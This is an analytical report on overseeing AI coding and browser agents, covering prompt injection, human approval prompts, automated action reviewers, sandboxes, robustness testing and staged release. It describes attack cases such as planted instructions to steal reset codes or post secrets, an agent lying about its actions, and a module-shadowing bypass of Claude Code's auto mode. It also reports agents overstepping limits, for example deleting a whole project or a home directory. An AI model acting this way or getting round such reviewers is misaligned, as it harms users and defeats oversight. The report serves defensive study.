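The study included no human participants, and a trusted display can help only people who read it. Suppose, for illustration, that people who read a request recognise attacks as often as these models did. If users read 90% of requests, the trusted display raises their catch rate from 27% to 88% and raises the relaxation factor from 1.4 to 8.5. If they read 15%, the catch rate rises only from 4.5% to 14.7%, and the factor from 1.05 to 1.17. A clearer display alone might not have helped the testers in Anthropic's study much, because the danger was already obvious.

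The agent's own explanation can cancel the benefit of the trusted display. In simulated attacks where the agent lied about its action, 54% succeeded when the user saw only the agent's description. With the trusted display, 3% succeeded against a simulated user who compared the display with the task. Against a simulated user who believed the agent's explanation, 54% still succeeded when the explanation was on the screen, and 5% succeeded when the researchers removed it. The language models, by contrast, did about as well with the explanation as without it.

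Tying approval to one exact action protects careless users too, because it does not depend on what they notice. Simulated attacks that changed the action after approval always succeeded when the approval covered a whole session, and always failed when the software stored the approved action and ran only that. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software frameworks for running agents and found that the action could change after approval in four of the eight where they could test this.

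An option to "allow similar" actions extends the effect of a careless approval. One tested attack tried to redirect an approved action to a new recipient. The option cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero against a simulated user who usually read the important details, because the permission covered only the original recipient. Against a user who approved 30% of requests without reading them, the option raised the success rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval also authorised later actions.

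A compromised agent can also keep asking until the user gives in. Kodathala and colleagues found that none of the seven frameworks they could test for this limited the number of requests within a run. Against the simulated user who usually read the important details, repeated requests always succeeded when there was no limit and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time when there was one. The researchers recommend capping the number of pending requests and blocking an agent after repeated refusals, but they accept that these measures only reduce the attacker's chances.

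## Choosing between a more robust agent, better supervision and tighter limits

A company whose agent does too much harm can make the agent harder to manipulate, have more of its harmful actions stopped, or reduce the damage each one can do. If L is the average loss from a harmful action that takes effect, the expected yearly loss from manipulation is

N·s·(1 − h)·L

Robustness training lowers s, better supervision raises h, and tighter permissions or an undo function lower L. An automated reviewer works like a second supervisor, so it multiplies the loss by its own miss rate.

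Ordinary errors also cause losses, and s does not affect them. The invented company's agents attempt 200 leaks and 1,000 equally harmful errors a year, and its supervisors catch 10% of both. The table shows how many leaks and errors take effect after a single change. The last row assumes that people still catch 10% of what the reviewer lets through.

| Change | Leaks | Errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
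| None | 180 | 900 | 1,080 |
| Attack success rate halved | 90 | 900 | 990 |
| Catch rate raised from 10% to 20% | 160 | 800 | 960 |
| Permissions that make half of all harmful actions impossible | 90 | 450 | 540 |
| Automated reviewer that blocks 83% of harmful actions | 31 | 153 | 184 |

Halving s removes only 8% of the harm here, so it looks like a poor choice. But if a leak does as much harm as 20 errors, halving s removes 40% of the harm, while the better catch rate still removes only 11%. Each remedy also reduces the benefit of the others. Once the reviewer is in place, the number of leaks prevented by halving s falls from 90 a year to about 15.

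### The case for starting elsewhere

Errors seem to be much more common than attacks. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. A wrong action by the model was a cause in 130 of them, and prompt injection was a cause in 21. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. Another agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory, which is what the symbol means in a command.

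We can't tell from these counts whether attacks or errors do more damage. The counts probably miss leaks that nobody noticed, and an attacker can go after the most valuable thing the agent can reach, while an error destroys whatever happens to be in the way. Given these counts, attacks would do more damage in total if the average attack did more than about six times as much harm as the average error. Also, if an agent is easy to rob, more people will try to rob it, but its quoting mistakes won't become more frequent just because someone profits from them.

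Another argument is that robustness may never be good enough to rely on. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gave a 20% chance that developers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transformed society, and a 35% chance that they never would. FAR.AI's researchers had built an opponent that beat a superhuman Go program in 97% of games and took less than 14% as much computing power to train. They preferred designs that stay safe when one component is fooled.

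Agents have become much harder to manipulate since then, as the 0.09% measured for Anthropic's newest models shows. But fault-tolerant design is still worthwhile as long as s is above zero and some possible losses are very large.

### Sandboxes, undo and separation

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, whatever it has been persuaded to do. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs by default without network access, in a sandbox that usually confines it to the current workspace, according to the company's *Agent approvals & security*.

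Most of an agent's work can fit inside tight limits such as a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use within OpenAI in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 needed access to something outside it, such as the network.

Sandboxes cause trouble when they are too tight. They contributed to 41 of the reports in Zhong's study, for example by blocking test suites and project builds. When a sandbox blocks a command, the software offers to rerun it outside the sandbox, and some users turn the sandbox off after seeing this offer repeatedly. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it from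 the agent.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that makes an agent's changes reversible. It keeps the changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them, and it shows the agent what each command changed. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. In 11 tasks where a routine command secretly destroyed files, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, it accepted the damage, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS needed an average of 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for ordinary Claude Code, and the agent succeeded about as often.

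Being able to undo an agent's actions does little against leaks. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested this approach using YoloFS on 682 coding tasks, many of which could end in a leak. Harm occurred in 21.2% of the tasks with YoloFS and 19.7% when the agent ran with no approval, a difference that could be due to chance.

Designers can also keep untrusted text away from the model that takes actions. A separate model with no tools reads the web pages and can pass on only a fixed kind of answer, such as a date or a price. An instruction planted in a page then reaches only a model that can't carry it out, although the attacker can still make that model return a false date or price.

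### Tasks that need private data and outside text

Some tasks are easy to divide this way. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* suggests asking the agent to track a package using details from the user's email and a tracking website. One component could extract the tracking number from the email, and another, with no access to the email account, could look it up and return a delivery date.

Tight limits are harder to set for an agent that is finding a restaurant for a group dinner. In an example from OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the agent checks the user's calendar and recent emails, then searches the web and finds a comment with malicious instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail account and send it to another site. A component that returned only names, prices and opening hours would be safer, but it would also leave out a reviewer's complaint that the place was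 too noisy for a group of ten.

An agent that answers customers' emails can hardly be divided, because it has to understand a stranger's message, look up private account records and send that stranger a reply. The company can block its access to passwords and other customers' records, but not to the records it needs for the reply. Only the agent's robustness and a check on the outgoing reply can stop an attacker from getting those records.

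Coding agents are often in a similar position, since they need outside documentation and packages as well as the company's own code. Starting with something other than robustness is therefore good advice for tasks that a designer can divide or reverse, but the case for it is much weaker for tasks like these. Tight limits reduce the number of tasks that depend on robustness, but users often want an agent most for the tasks that remain.

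### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Companies have increasingly turned to automated reviewers for actions that limits can't rule out. Anthropic introduced one in Claude Code as "auto mode" and made it the default for new sessions on most of its paid plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that a later release extended this to every plan. As Anthropic describes it, auto mode works as follows:

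1. A filter scans the files, web pages and command output that the agent is about to read. If something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the filter adds a warning. The agent still receives the text.
2. When the agent proposes an action, fixed rules allow those that can't change anything, such as searching files, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review in the version history. Auto mode sets aside any broad rules the user has written, such as permission to run all Python commands.
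3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the reviewer. In its first stage, the reviewer gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage objects, a second stage considers the same information again, this time reasoning through it before deciding.
5. If the second stage also objects, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way to proceed. After repeated blocks, the software asks the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

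Anthropic withholds the agent's own commentary from the reviewer, because a manipulated or overeager agent might argue persuasively that its action is safe. It also withholds the content of the files and pages the agent has read, because that is where an attacker plants instructions. In the .env story, the reviewer could object without seeing the planted line, because it would see a request to add a payment library followed by a command that posts a file of passwords to an unknown address.

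The drawback is that the reviewer sometimes can't tell where a detail came from. If an agent asks to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked up the name or made it up. Even so, the reviewer did worse on a test set of overeager actions when Anthropic gave it the missing material.

Anthropic later added a category of actions, including sending code or secrets outside, that the reviewer should never approve, even if the user asks. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

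### What Anthropic's figures show

In tests Anthropic published in March 2026, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5%. At those rates, a session with 250 harmless actions would have about one mistaken block with the full reviewer and about 21 with only the first stage.

The second stage also increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. The reviewer missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, up from 6.6%, and 5.7% of artificial attempts to send data out, up from 1.8%. Because there were only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

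In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 89% of a set of 1,053 commands, of which its paid testers had caught 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that it allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, hardly more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. As in breast screening, the two reviewers tended to miss the same things, so a company shouldn't multiply their miss rates as if they were independent.

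Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each harmful action for severity and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, occurred without an explicit request in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones.

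Flagged sessions are not a random sample, so these percentages don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 sessions involve serious harm in either mode, and the safety systems flag all 10, but they flag 160 sessions in total in manual mode and 400 in auto mode. Serious harm would then appear in 6.25% of flagged manual sessions and 2.5% of flagged auto mode sessions, even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Users also choose their mode, and those who approve every action by hand may be the ones working on production systems.

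The comparison with the testers is better evidence because both sides judged the same commands. It supports using auto mode over relying on a typical user who clicks through prompts. Anthropic does not claim that auto mode beats a careful user, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Outside tests and other reviewers

An automated reviewer's catch rate depends on the kind of danger, just as a person's does. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with other companies' models as the agent and the reviewer, on tasks where naively carrying out a developer's request does harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks, compared with 19.7% without approval, so auto mode prevented about a quarter of it. The agent also completed fewer tasks safely (44% compared with 57%). The comparison is rough because Anthropic's own models might have done better and the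 runs without approval used different software around the agent.

The reviewer did poorly in part because a command's text may not reveal what it does. "make clean" is a standard command for removing temporary build files, but what it deletes in a given project depends on a file that the reviewer may never see, and it could delete the source code and its whole history. When Wu's team hid the damage inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run, harm occurred in 63% of tasks with auto mode and 72% with no approval.

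Their alternative, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and where the command tried to connect. A model compares this record with the user's request, and Caper then either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. The share of tasks that ended in harm fell to 6.7% in the first set and 7.8% in the second, and Caper blocked only 1% of harmless versions of the hidden-damage tasks. When the model had to predict a command's effects instead of observing them, it blocked 62% of the harmless versions. The team did not test attackers who adapt to Caper, for example by writing code that does no harm when it detects the isolated copy.

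Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode, checks only actions that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues report that it denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of artificial prompt injections involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads. But in Trajectory Labs' test, turning it on cut successful attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol by only about 70%. The two tests used different attacks and tasks, and some of the harm in Trajectory Labs' test may have been possible without leaving the sandbox.

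If a reviewer blocks 89% of the harmful actions that manipulation causes, the company can accept an s about nine times as high as with no reviewer. If the reviewer blocks 25%, the company can accept an s only about 1.3 times as high. Before relying on the larger number, a company would need to measure the reviewer on actions its own agent took after an attack had succeeded.

The reviewer also has to resist manipulation. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and they do not expect such reviewers to offer guarantees. FAR.AI had warned in 2023 that safety schemes built on helper models fail if something exploits the helper. Automated review therefore moves part of the robustness requirement from the agent to the reviewer, which is still an improvement if the reviewer never reads the attacker's text.

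### Fewer prompts and better ones

People can concentrate on the decisions that matter if software handles the rest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a move towards graduated oversight, in which the operator may review a plan, edit a proposed action, redirect the agent or rely on it to flag irreversible steps, depending on the stakes. In OpenAI's snapshot, Auto-review approved all but 7 of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials, so the user had to answer only 3 questions.

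In Yan's experiment, automated review removed almost half the prompts and cut the time people spent on them from 142 seconds to 120, but it did not raise the catch rate. Even if fewer prompts kept people as fresh as Anthropic's testers were early in a session, they would still miss most dangerous commands.

Prompts would therefore have to be better as well as fewer. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show an action's consequences and whether the user can reverse it. They also want users to be able to rule out a whole approach instead of refusing a single action. In the .env story, the developer could then forbid sending the file anywhere, and the agent couldn't ask again with a new address. These recommendations come from a survey and interviews, and nobody has yet shown how much they raise h.

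People are more attentive when they review plans, and the review can catch a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it, but it is a weak defence against planted text.

### Pausing when nobody is watching

OpenAI's browser agent Operator had a "watch mode" that required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. OpenAI's browser, Atlas, likewise paused on sites such as banks to make sure the user was watching, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*.

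Neither product is still available. OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which kept watch mode but has also been discontinued. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working. Their successor, the cloud browser, can keep working after the user closes the computer. By default, it asks before opening a new website. It also pauses for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as a payment.

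OpenAI now asks the user to make particular decisions and no longer requires them to watch. This probably removes little protection for payments, where it is obvious when the user needs to decide. It may remove more protection against leaks, because a manipulated agent can send private details through an ordinary-looking web form without triggering a confirmation, and a user who was watching might have noticed. But watching is a weak safeguard too, since more than a quarter of the drivers in Volvo's experiments crashed while looking straight at the obstacle.

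### Rotation and planted alarms

Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks, shifts for long tasks, and rotating people between doing a task with and without an agent. The best experimental evidence for rotation is the 1996 flight simulator experiment, where ten minutes of monitoring the gauges by hand helped people catch later failures. No comparable experiment has measured this for people who supervise AI agents. Rotation is also easier to arrange for a team that supervises full time than for a developer using an agent alone.

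Planted dangerous commands can improve supervision as well as measure it. Mitchell and colleagues call them canaries, and suggest that a supervisor who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Planted commands also make dangerous prompts more common, which should lower the share that people miss.

To make one prompt in ten dangerous, a company would have to add about 11 fake ones a day for a user who answers 100 real ones, which few users would tolerate. If an automated reviewer left the user with one real prompt a day, one fake every nine days would be enough. Planted alarms are much more practical once a company has cut the number of prompts. The laboratory sessions were short, however, so it is uncertain whether planted alarms would work as well with such long gaps between them.

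Users may learn to recognise canaries as fakes, and managers may use the results to judge staff, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge as a form of workplace surveillance. They also suggest that the person who reviews an agent's work shouldn't be the one who benefits from approving it. Canaries don't remove this conflict of interest for a developer with a deadline.

### Supporting the supervisor or relying on accountability

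Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi want companies to treat the needs of supervisors as seriously as the capability of agents. They argue that better explanations and logs will not be enough, because people rarely study the details and a confident explanation can make them trust the agent too much. They recommend combining several measures, including some that still work when the supervisor's judgement is failing, such as breaks, canaries and audits.

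Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, said that people who approve an agent's actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*. Amazon instead prefers what Brandwine calls end-to-end accountability. Each agent has its own identity, the logs record on whose behalf it acted, and whoever deployed it is accountable for the result even if they approved none of the steps.

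Accountability does not stop a leak by itself, but it may lead the person who deploys an agent to choose narrower permissions, because more of the loss falls on them. Holding them accountable is fair if they can control the permissions and know what the agent is likely to do. Otherwise, it resembles what happened after the Tempe crash, when only the operator faced charges for a system the company had designed.

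Besides relying on accountability, Amazon prohibits certain destructive actions outright, caps each agent's privileges, and generates narrower permissions for each task. Brandwine warned that an agent without permission to delete a database may look for another way to do it. Blocking one command is therefore a weaker limit than preventing the deletion by any means. Brandwine also said that explaining the reason for the prohibition gave much better results.

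The Next Web also reports that Google Cloud now has AI agents handle routine security work while people oversee them without approving every action. IBM is stricter about accountability and warns that a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". The companies making this case sell agents or the services to run them, and approval prompts slow their customers down. But Anthropic's and Yan's experiments support the narrow point that approving every step protects people poorly.

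The evidence favours first removing permissions the task doesn't need and making changes reversible, because these measures reduce harm from both attacks and errors and depend least on people paying attention. The next priority is an automated reviewer, preferably one that observes what a command does. For agents that must still combine private data, outside text and a way to send information, improving robustness is a better use of the next month than further work on prompts. Raising a catch rate from 5% to 17% prevents about an eighth of the harm, while halving s prevents half the harm from attacks.

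### Duties under the EU AI Act

The law may require some of these remedies regardless of how they compare. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An ordinary coding assistant would not usually count as high-risk, but an agent that ranks candidates by reading their CVs could, and an applicant can easily plant instructions in a CV.

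Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to monitor for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, and intervene or override them. An automated reviewer could support the overseers but could not replace them. Telling overseers about automation bias may not achieve much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions do not prevent it.

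Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. This includes resilience against outsiders who try to change how the system behaves by exploiting its weaknesses, which fits prompt injection. The act sets no figure for s or h and doesn't say how to trade one off against the other. Because the two articles impose separate duties, a provider could not excuse an easily manipulated agent by pointing to the person who approves its decisions.

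The act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems, and a year later for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A provider therefore needs to check the amended text for the date that applies to its system.

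## Testing robustness and deciding on release

The AI Act requires robustness and human oversight but sets no numerical threshold for either, so a company has to choose its own thresholds and test whether its agent meets them.

### The order of the tests

Testing should start with the agent alone, with its filters and automated reviewer switched off, because some users will turn off such safeguards and attackers will sometimes get past them. Testers plant instructions in the kinds of material the agent will read in use and count how often it attempts the harmful action. The attacks have to arrive by a realistic route. GPT-5.6 rarely followed injected instructions typed straight into the chat but did so more often when they came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

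Testers then repeat the attacks on the version customers will get, with every safeguard on. They count the harmful actions that get through and the attacks that the agent resists but refers to the user, since a careless user may approve those. The company should measure this combined rate directly, because the agent and the reviewer may fail on the same attacks.

The supervisor's catch rate needs a separate test, in which commands are planted while people do ordinary work. A security tester who answers the agent's prompts knows an attack is under way, so the tester's refusals are weak evidence of how a busy user would respond. The planted commands should resemble those that got past the automated reviewer, because users never see the ones it blocks.

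The last step is to put both rates into the formula for residual risk, separately for each kind of attack. Both rates are estimates, so it is safer to use the upper end of the range for s and the lower end for h. If tests show that s is at most 0.4% and h is at least 12%, then no more than about 0.35% of attacks should cause harm.

### Why a clean record under supervision is weak evidence

A year without a leak is no substitute for testing an agent, because the agent may have faced few attacks. Suppose it gives in to 2% of attacks and its users catch 90% of those failures before they cause a leak. With 50 attacks in the year, the expected number of leaks is 0.1, and about nine such years in ten would pass without one. If attackers then make 100,000 attempts a year, the expected number rises to 200 with the same agent and users. If the company has also dropped the approval prompts because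 nothing had gone wrong, it rises to 2,000.

Counting users' interventions doesn't solve this, because fewer interventions could mean that the agent has improved or that its users have stopped looking. Zhao, Salako and colleagues discuss the same problem for cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). They accept that the trend in takeovers by safety drivers can help a company plan its testing, but argue against basing safety decisions on it.

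When a safety driver takes over from a self-driving car, developers can load the car's recording of the scene into a simulator and let the driving software carry on as if nobody had touched the controls. They also have to model how other road users would have reacted. If the simulated car hits something, they count a collision that the driver prevented. In 2020, Waymo published such an analysis covering 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a safety driver. Its cars had been in 18 actual collisions or lighter contacts, and the simulations added 29. The actual record therefore contained fewer than two in five of the contacts that the cars would have had on their own.

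Developers of AI agents can do something similar. When a user refuses an action or interrupts, the software can save a copy of the workspace and the conversation. A copy of the agent continues from that point in isolation, with fake passwords and no real network. Because an agent may act differently each time, developers should run each case several times. They should also replay some approved actions, in case users let something harmful through. But replaying can only reveal failures that somebody or something provoked. If no attacker has targeted the agent yet, developers have to attack it themselves.

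### The July 2026 test by Trajectory Labs

Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. It ran each scenario 10 times, for 720 attempts per model and setting. An attack counted as successful if the agent took an action that would have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or helping to steal a password.

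| Models | Attacks that succeeded without added safeguards | With an automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The 0.09% is two successes in 2,160 attempts across the three Claude models. GPT-5.6 Sol's figures are 137 and 42 successes in 720 attempts, so the gap between the companies is far too large to be due to chance.

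However, the testers had optimised their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, and then used them unchanged. An attacker who worked directly against Opus 5 might have found more effective attacks. It is hard to tell whether this method favoured either company. Attacks built on one Claude model might carry over best to other Claude models, or Anthropic might since have trained away the weaknesses they relied on.

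Anthropic, which paid for the test, notes that the testers left out the safeguards in both companies' own browser extensions, and that OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results. The 5.83% may therefore have been out of date by then.

### Newer models and attackers who adapt

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives fuller figures. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The safeguard is the filter for planted instructions, except in the browser test, where it is all of auto mode.

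| Setting | Attacker | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, 110 scenarios | Reuses attacks found against Opus 4.7 | 2.64% (10) | 0% (0) |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Adapts to the test scenarios | 0.07% (2) | 0.07% (2) |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Adapts to the test scenarios | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Adapts, after longer and more varied training | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |

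The last two rows show the same agent on the same tasks, with only the attacker changed. The jump was even larger for Opus 5, from 2.68% to 90.93% without the filter and from 0.39% to 18.21% with it. The attacker is a program from Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, and had 200 attempts at each scenario.

Anthropic considers this attacker much better placed than a real one, who doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. That objection is fair for a company's private systems but weaker for a popular coding agent, because an attacker can install a copy and test attacks on it privately, using a public project's code.

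All the successful attacks in the last row without the filter were against a different model, the older Claude Opus 4.8. A safety classifier passes requests to that model when they look as if they might help someone hack a computer, and it did so for about 64% of requests in that test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The diverted requests may have been more dangerous, though, so Fable 5.1 would not necessarily have resisted them. Users are served by both models, and a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed the problem.

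Auto mode blocked everything in the July test, but on 27 August Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, described an attack designed to get past it. The security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to download and unpack an archive, then run code that imports a standard Python module. That module loads another one called "struct", and Python picked up a file of that name from the archive and ran the attacker's code. By Rehberger's count, the attack works 80% of the time. In a few cases, auto mode even blocked the agent's attempts to stop the harmful code.

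Results on fixed sets of attacks can mislead even when the sets are large. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) tested two models against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to talk the model into something harmful. Fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts per model. Almost all the confirmed successes came from an attacking model that rewrote its request after each refusal, usually within the first two rewrites. Prompt injections are a different kind of attack, but adapting after each failure should help attackers there too.

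Fixed sets of test attacks also become outdated. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reported that in July, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, the benchmark had nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, and the success rate against Opus 5 was 4.8%. The rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

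The success rate s has to match what N counts. In July, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. So s should be 3.1% if N counts individual attempts, and 20.0% if N counts attackers who each try 15 times.

Both companies have since released newer models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* is dated 9 November 2026, so the figures for Fable 5.1 describe an earlier version. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as more resistant to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a more resistant model may still be manipulated often. In the study of coding agents that control physical equipment, planted instructions worked on GPT-6 Astra more than 80% of the time.

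### What zero successes can prove

If an agent resists n independent attacks in a row, the 95% upper confidence bound on s is about 3/n, because the chance of resisting all n, (1 − s)ⁿ, falls to 5% at about that value. The same calculation bounds a driver's miss rate after a run of simulated malfunctions without a crash. Zhao and colleagues stress that 95% confidence is not a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound.

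For 720 attempts without a success, the bound is 0.42%. But the attempts were not all independent, because Trajectory Labs ran each scenario 10 times. An agent that resists a planted instruction once will probably resist it again. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent, the bound is 4.2%.

The browser test of Fable 5.1 gives some idea of where the answer lies between these. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded, all in 10 of the 110 scenarios. If the attempts had been independent, the successes would have been spread over about 26 scenarios. After the usual correction for clustering, the 1,100 attempts count as at most about 400 independent ones. If Trajectory Labs' repeats overlap to the same degree, its 720 attempts count as about 260, and the bound is 1.1%.

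Smaller tests leave more uncertainty about the attack success rate. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline partly on zero successes in 129 browser scenarios, which is compatible with an attack success rate of up to 2.3%. *CodeIPI*, an open test for coding agents from the UK government's AI Security Institute, has 35 tasks with planted instructions. An agent that resisted all of them could still fail against 8% of such attacks. The test is useful for finding a weak agent, but even a perfect score couldn't show that an agent meets a strict limit on attack success.

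The company would need about 26,000 independent trials without a successful attack to show that it meets the 0.0116% limit from the earlier example, in which users catch 13.6% of harmful actions. That is about 14 times the 1,804 attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark, and slight rewordings of one attack would not count as independent trials. If one attack succeeded, the company would need about 41,000 trials in total.

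Even a sufficiently robust agent could fail this test. If its true rate of successful attacks were half the limit, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 26,000 trials without one succeeding. At a tenth of the limit, the chance would be 74%. After a failure, the company will want to fix the agent and test it again, but it can't reuse the attacks that the fix addressed.

Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems, attacked auto mode's reviewer and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, Apollo rightly tested it on a second set of attacks that it had kept back. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. A fix can open new gaps, so testers should rerun the old attacks as well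 as try new ones.

Evidence from before the test can reduce the number of trials needed. Zhao and colleagues developed a method for this, which they call conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, for example that they are 80% confident that s is no more than a tenth of the limit. The calculation then uses the least favourable spread of possible rates that fits this belief, which here is an 80% chance that s is exactly a tenth of the limit and a 20% chance that it is just above the limit. About 15,000 clean trials would then make it 95% probable that the agent meets the limit of 0.0116%. If the assessor were 50% confident at the start, about 28,000 would be needed.

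Such confidence in a car can come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional means, or from the record of similar systems. For an AI agent, it might come from ordinary software that blocks certain actions regardless of the model's output. The record of similar agents is a poor basis for confidence, since Rehberger's attack came so soon after 720 clean attempts.

Calculations of this kind do not cover attacks unlike those in the test. OpenAI similarly cautioned in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

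### When testing cannot reach the requirement

Most companies cannot run 26,000 independent test attacks, but they can still release an agent responsibly if they limit how many attacks it faces, limit what a successful attack can do, or openly accept more harm.

A staged release limits the number of attacks, N. Assuming supervisors stop no attacks, the expected harm stays within T as long as N is no more than T divided by the upper bound on s. The table uses the same tolerance as before, 10 harmful actions a year.

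| Independent trials without a success | Upper bound on s | Attacks a year the agent may face |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 4.2% | 240 |
| 720 | 0.42% | 2,400 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100,000 |

If a full release would attract 100,000 attempts, 720 independent trials justify releasing the agent to about 2.4% of users. This assumes that attackers target all users equally. But they may ignore a product until enough people use it, so seeing few attacks in a pilot is no evidence that there will be few in the next stage.

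The pilot shows how many prompts people answer, how many dangerous ones they catch, and how often the agent refers a doubtful action to them. It won't lower the bound on s by itself, because the company doesn't know how many attacks the agent has resisted. If pilot users consent, the company can plant harmless attacks of its own in the material their agents read and count each as a trial.

Anthropic released auto mode in stages. On 14 August 2026, it began making auto mode the default for individual and team plans, as it already was for its own staff. Business customers on enterprise plans and cloud platforms still had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review it. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps. Willison reported Rehberger's attack 13 days into the first public stage, so new evidence can emerge even in a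 short gap between stages.

Narrowing an agent's permissions limits what a successful attack can do. Verifying those limits takes less statistical evidence than verifying that the agent resists manipulation, because engineers can check directly whether ordinary software enforces a rule.

The remaining option is to tolerate more harm. If the company in the example released its agent to everyone after 720 independent trials, it would have to accept the possibility of about 420 harmful actions a year instead of 10. That could be reasonable if each one did little damage. But the company should state the new figure, especially to customers who would bear the losses. Otherwise it will be tempted to keep the old tolerance and assume a catch rate high enough to meet it.

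### Two release decisions

Suppose a company has built two agents. The first reads a user's email and drafts replies. It can't send them or contact outside addresses, so an attack succeeds only if it adds something to a draft, such as a private detail or a false bank account number, and the user then sends it. The second agent reads suppliers' invoices and pays them after a clerk approves each payment. The table shows the release decision for each agent and for a restricted version of the second. The number of attempts, the tolerances and the test results are invented.

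| | Drafts replies | Pays any account | Pays approved accounts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year that could do harm | 20,000 | 20,000 | 200 |
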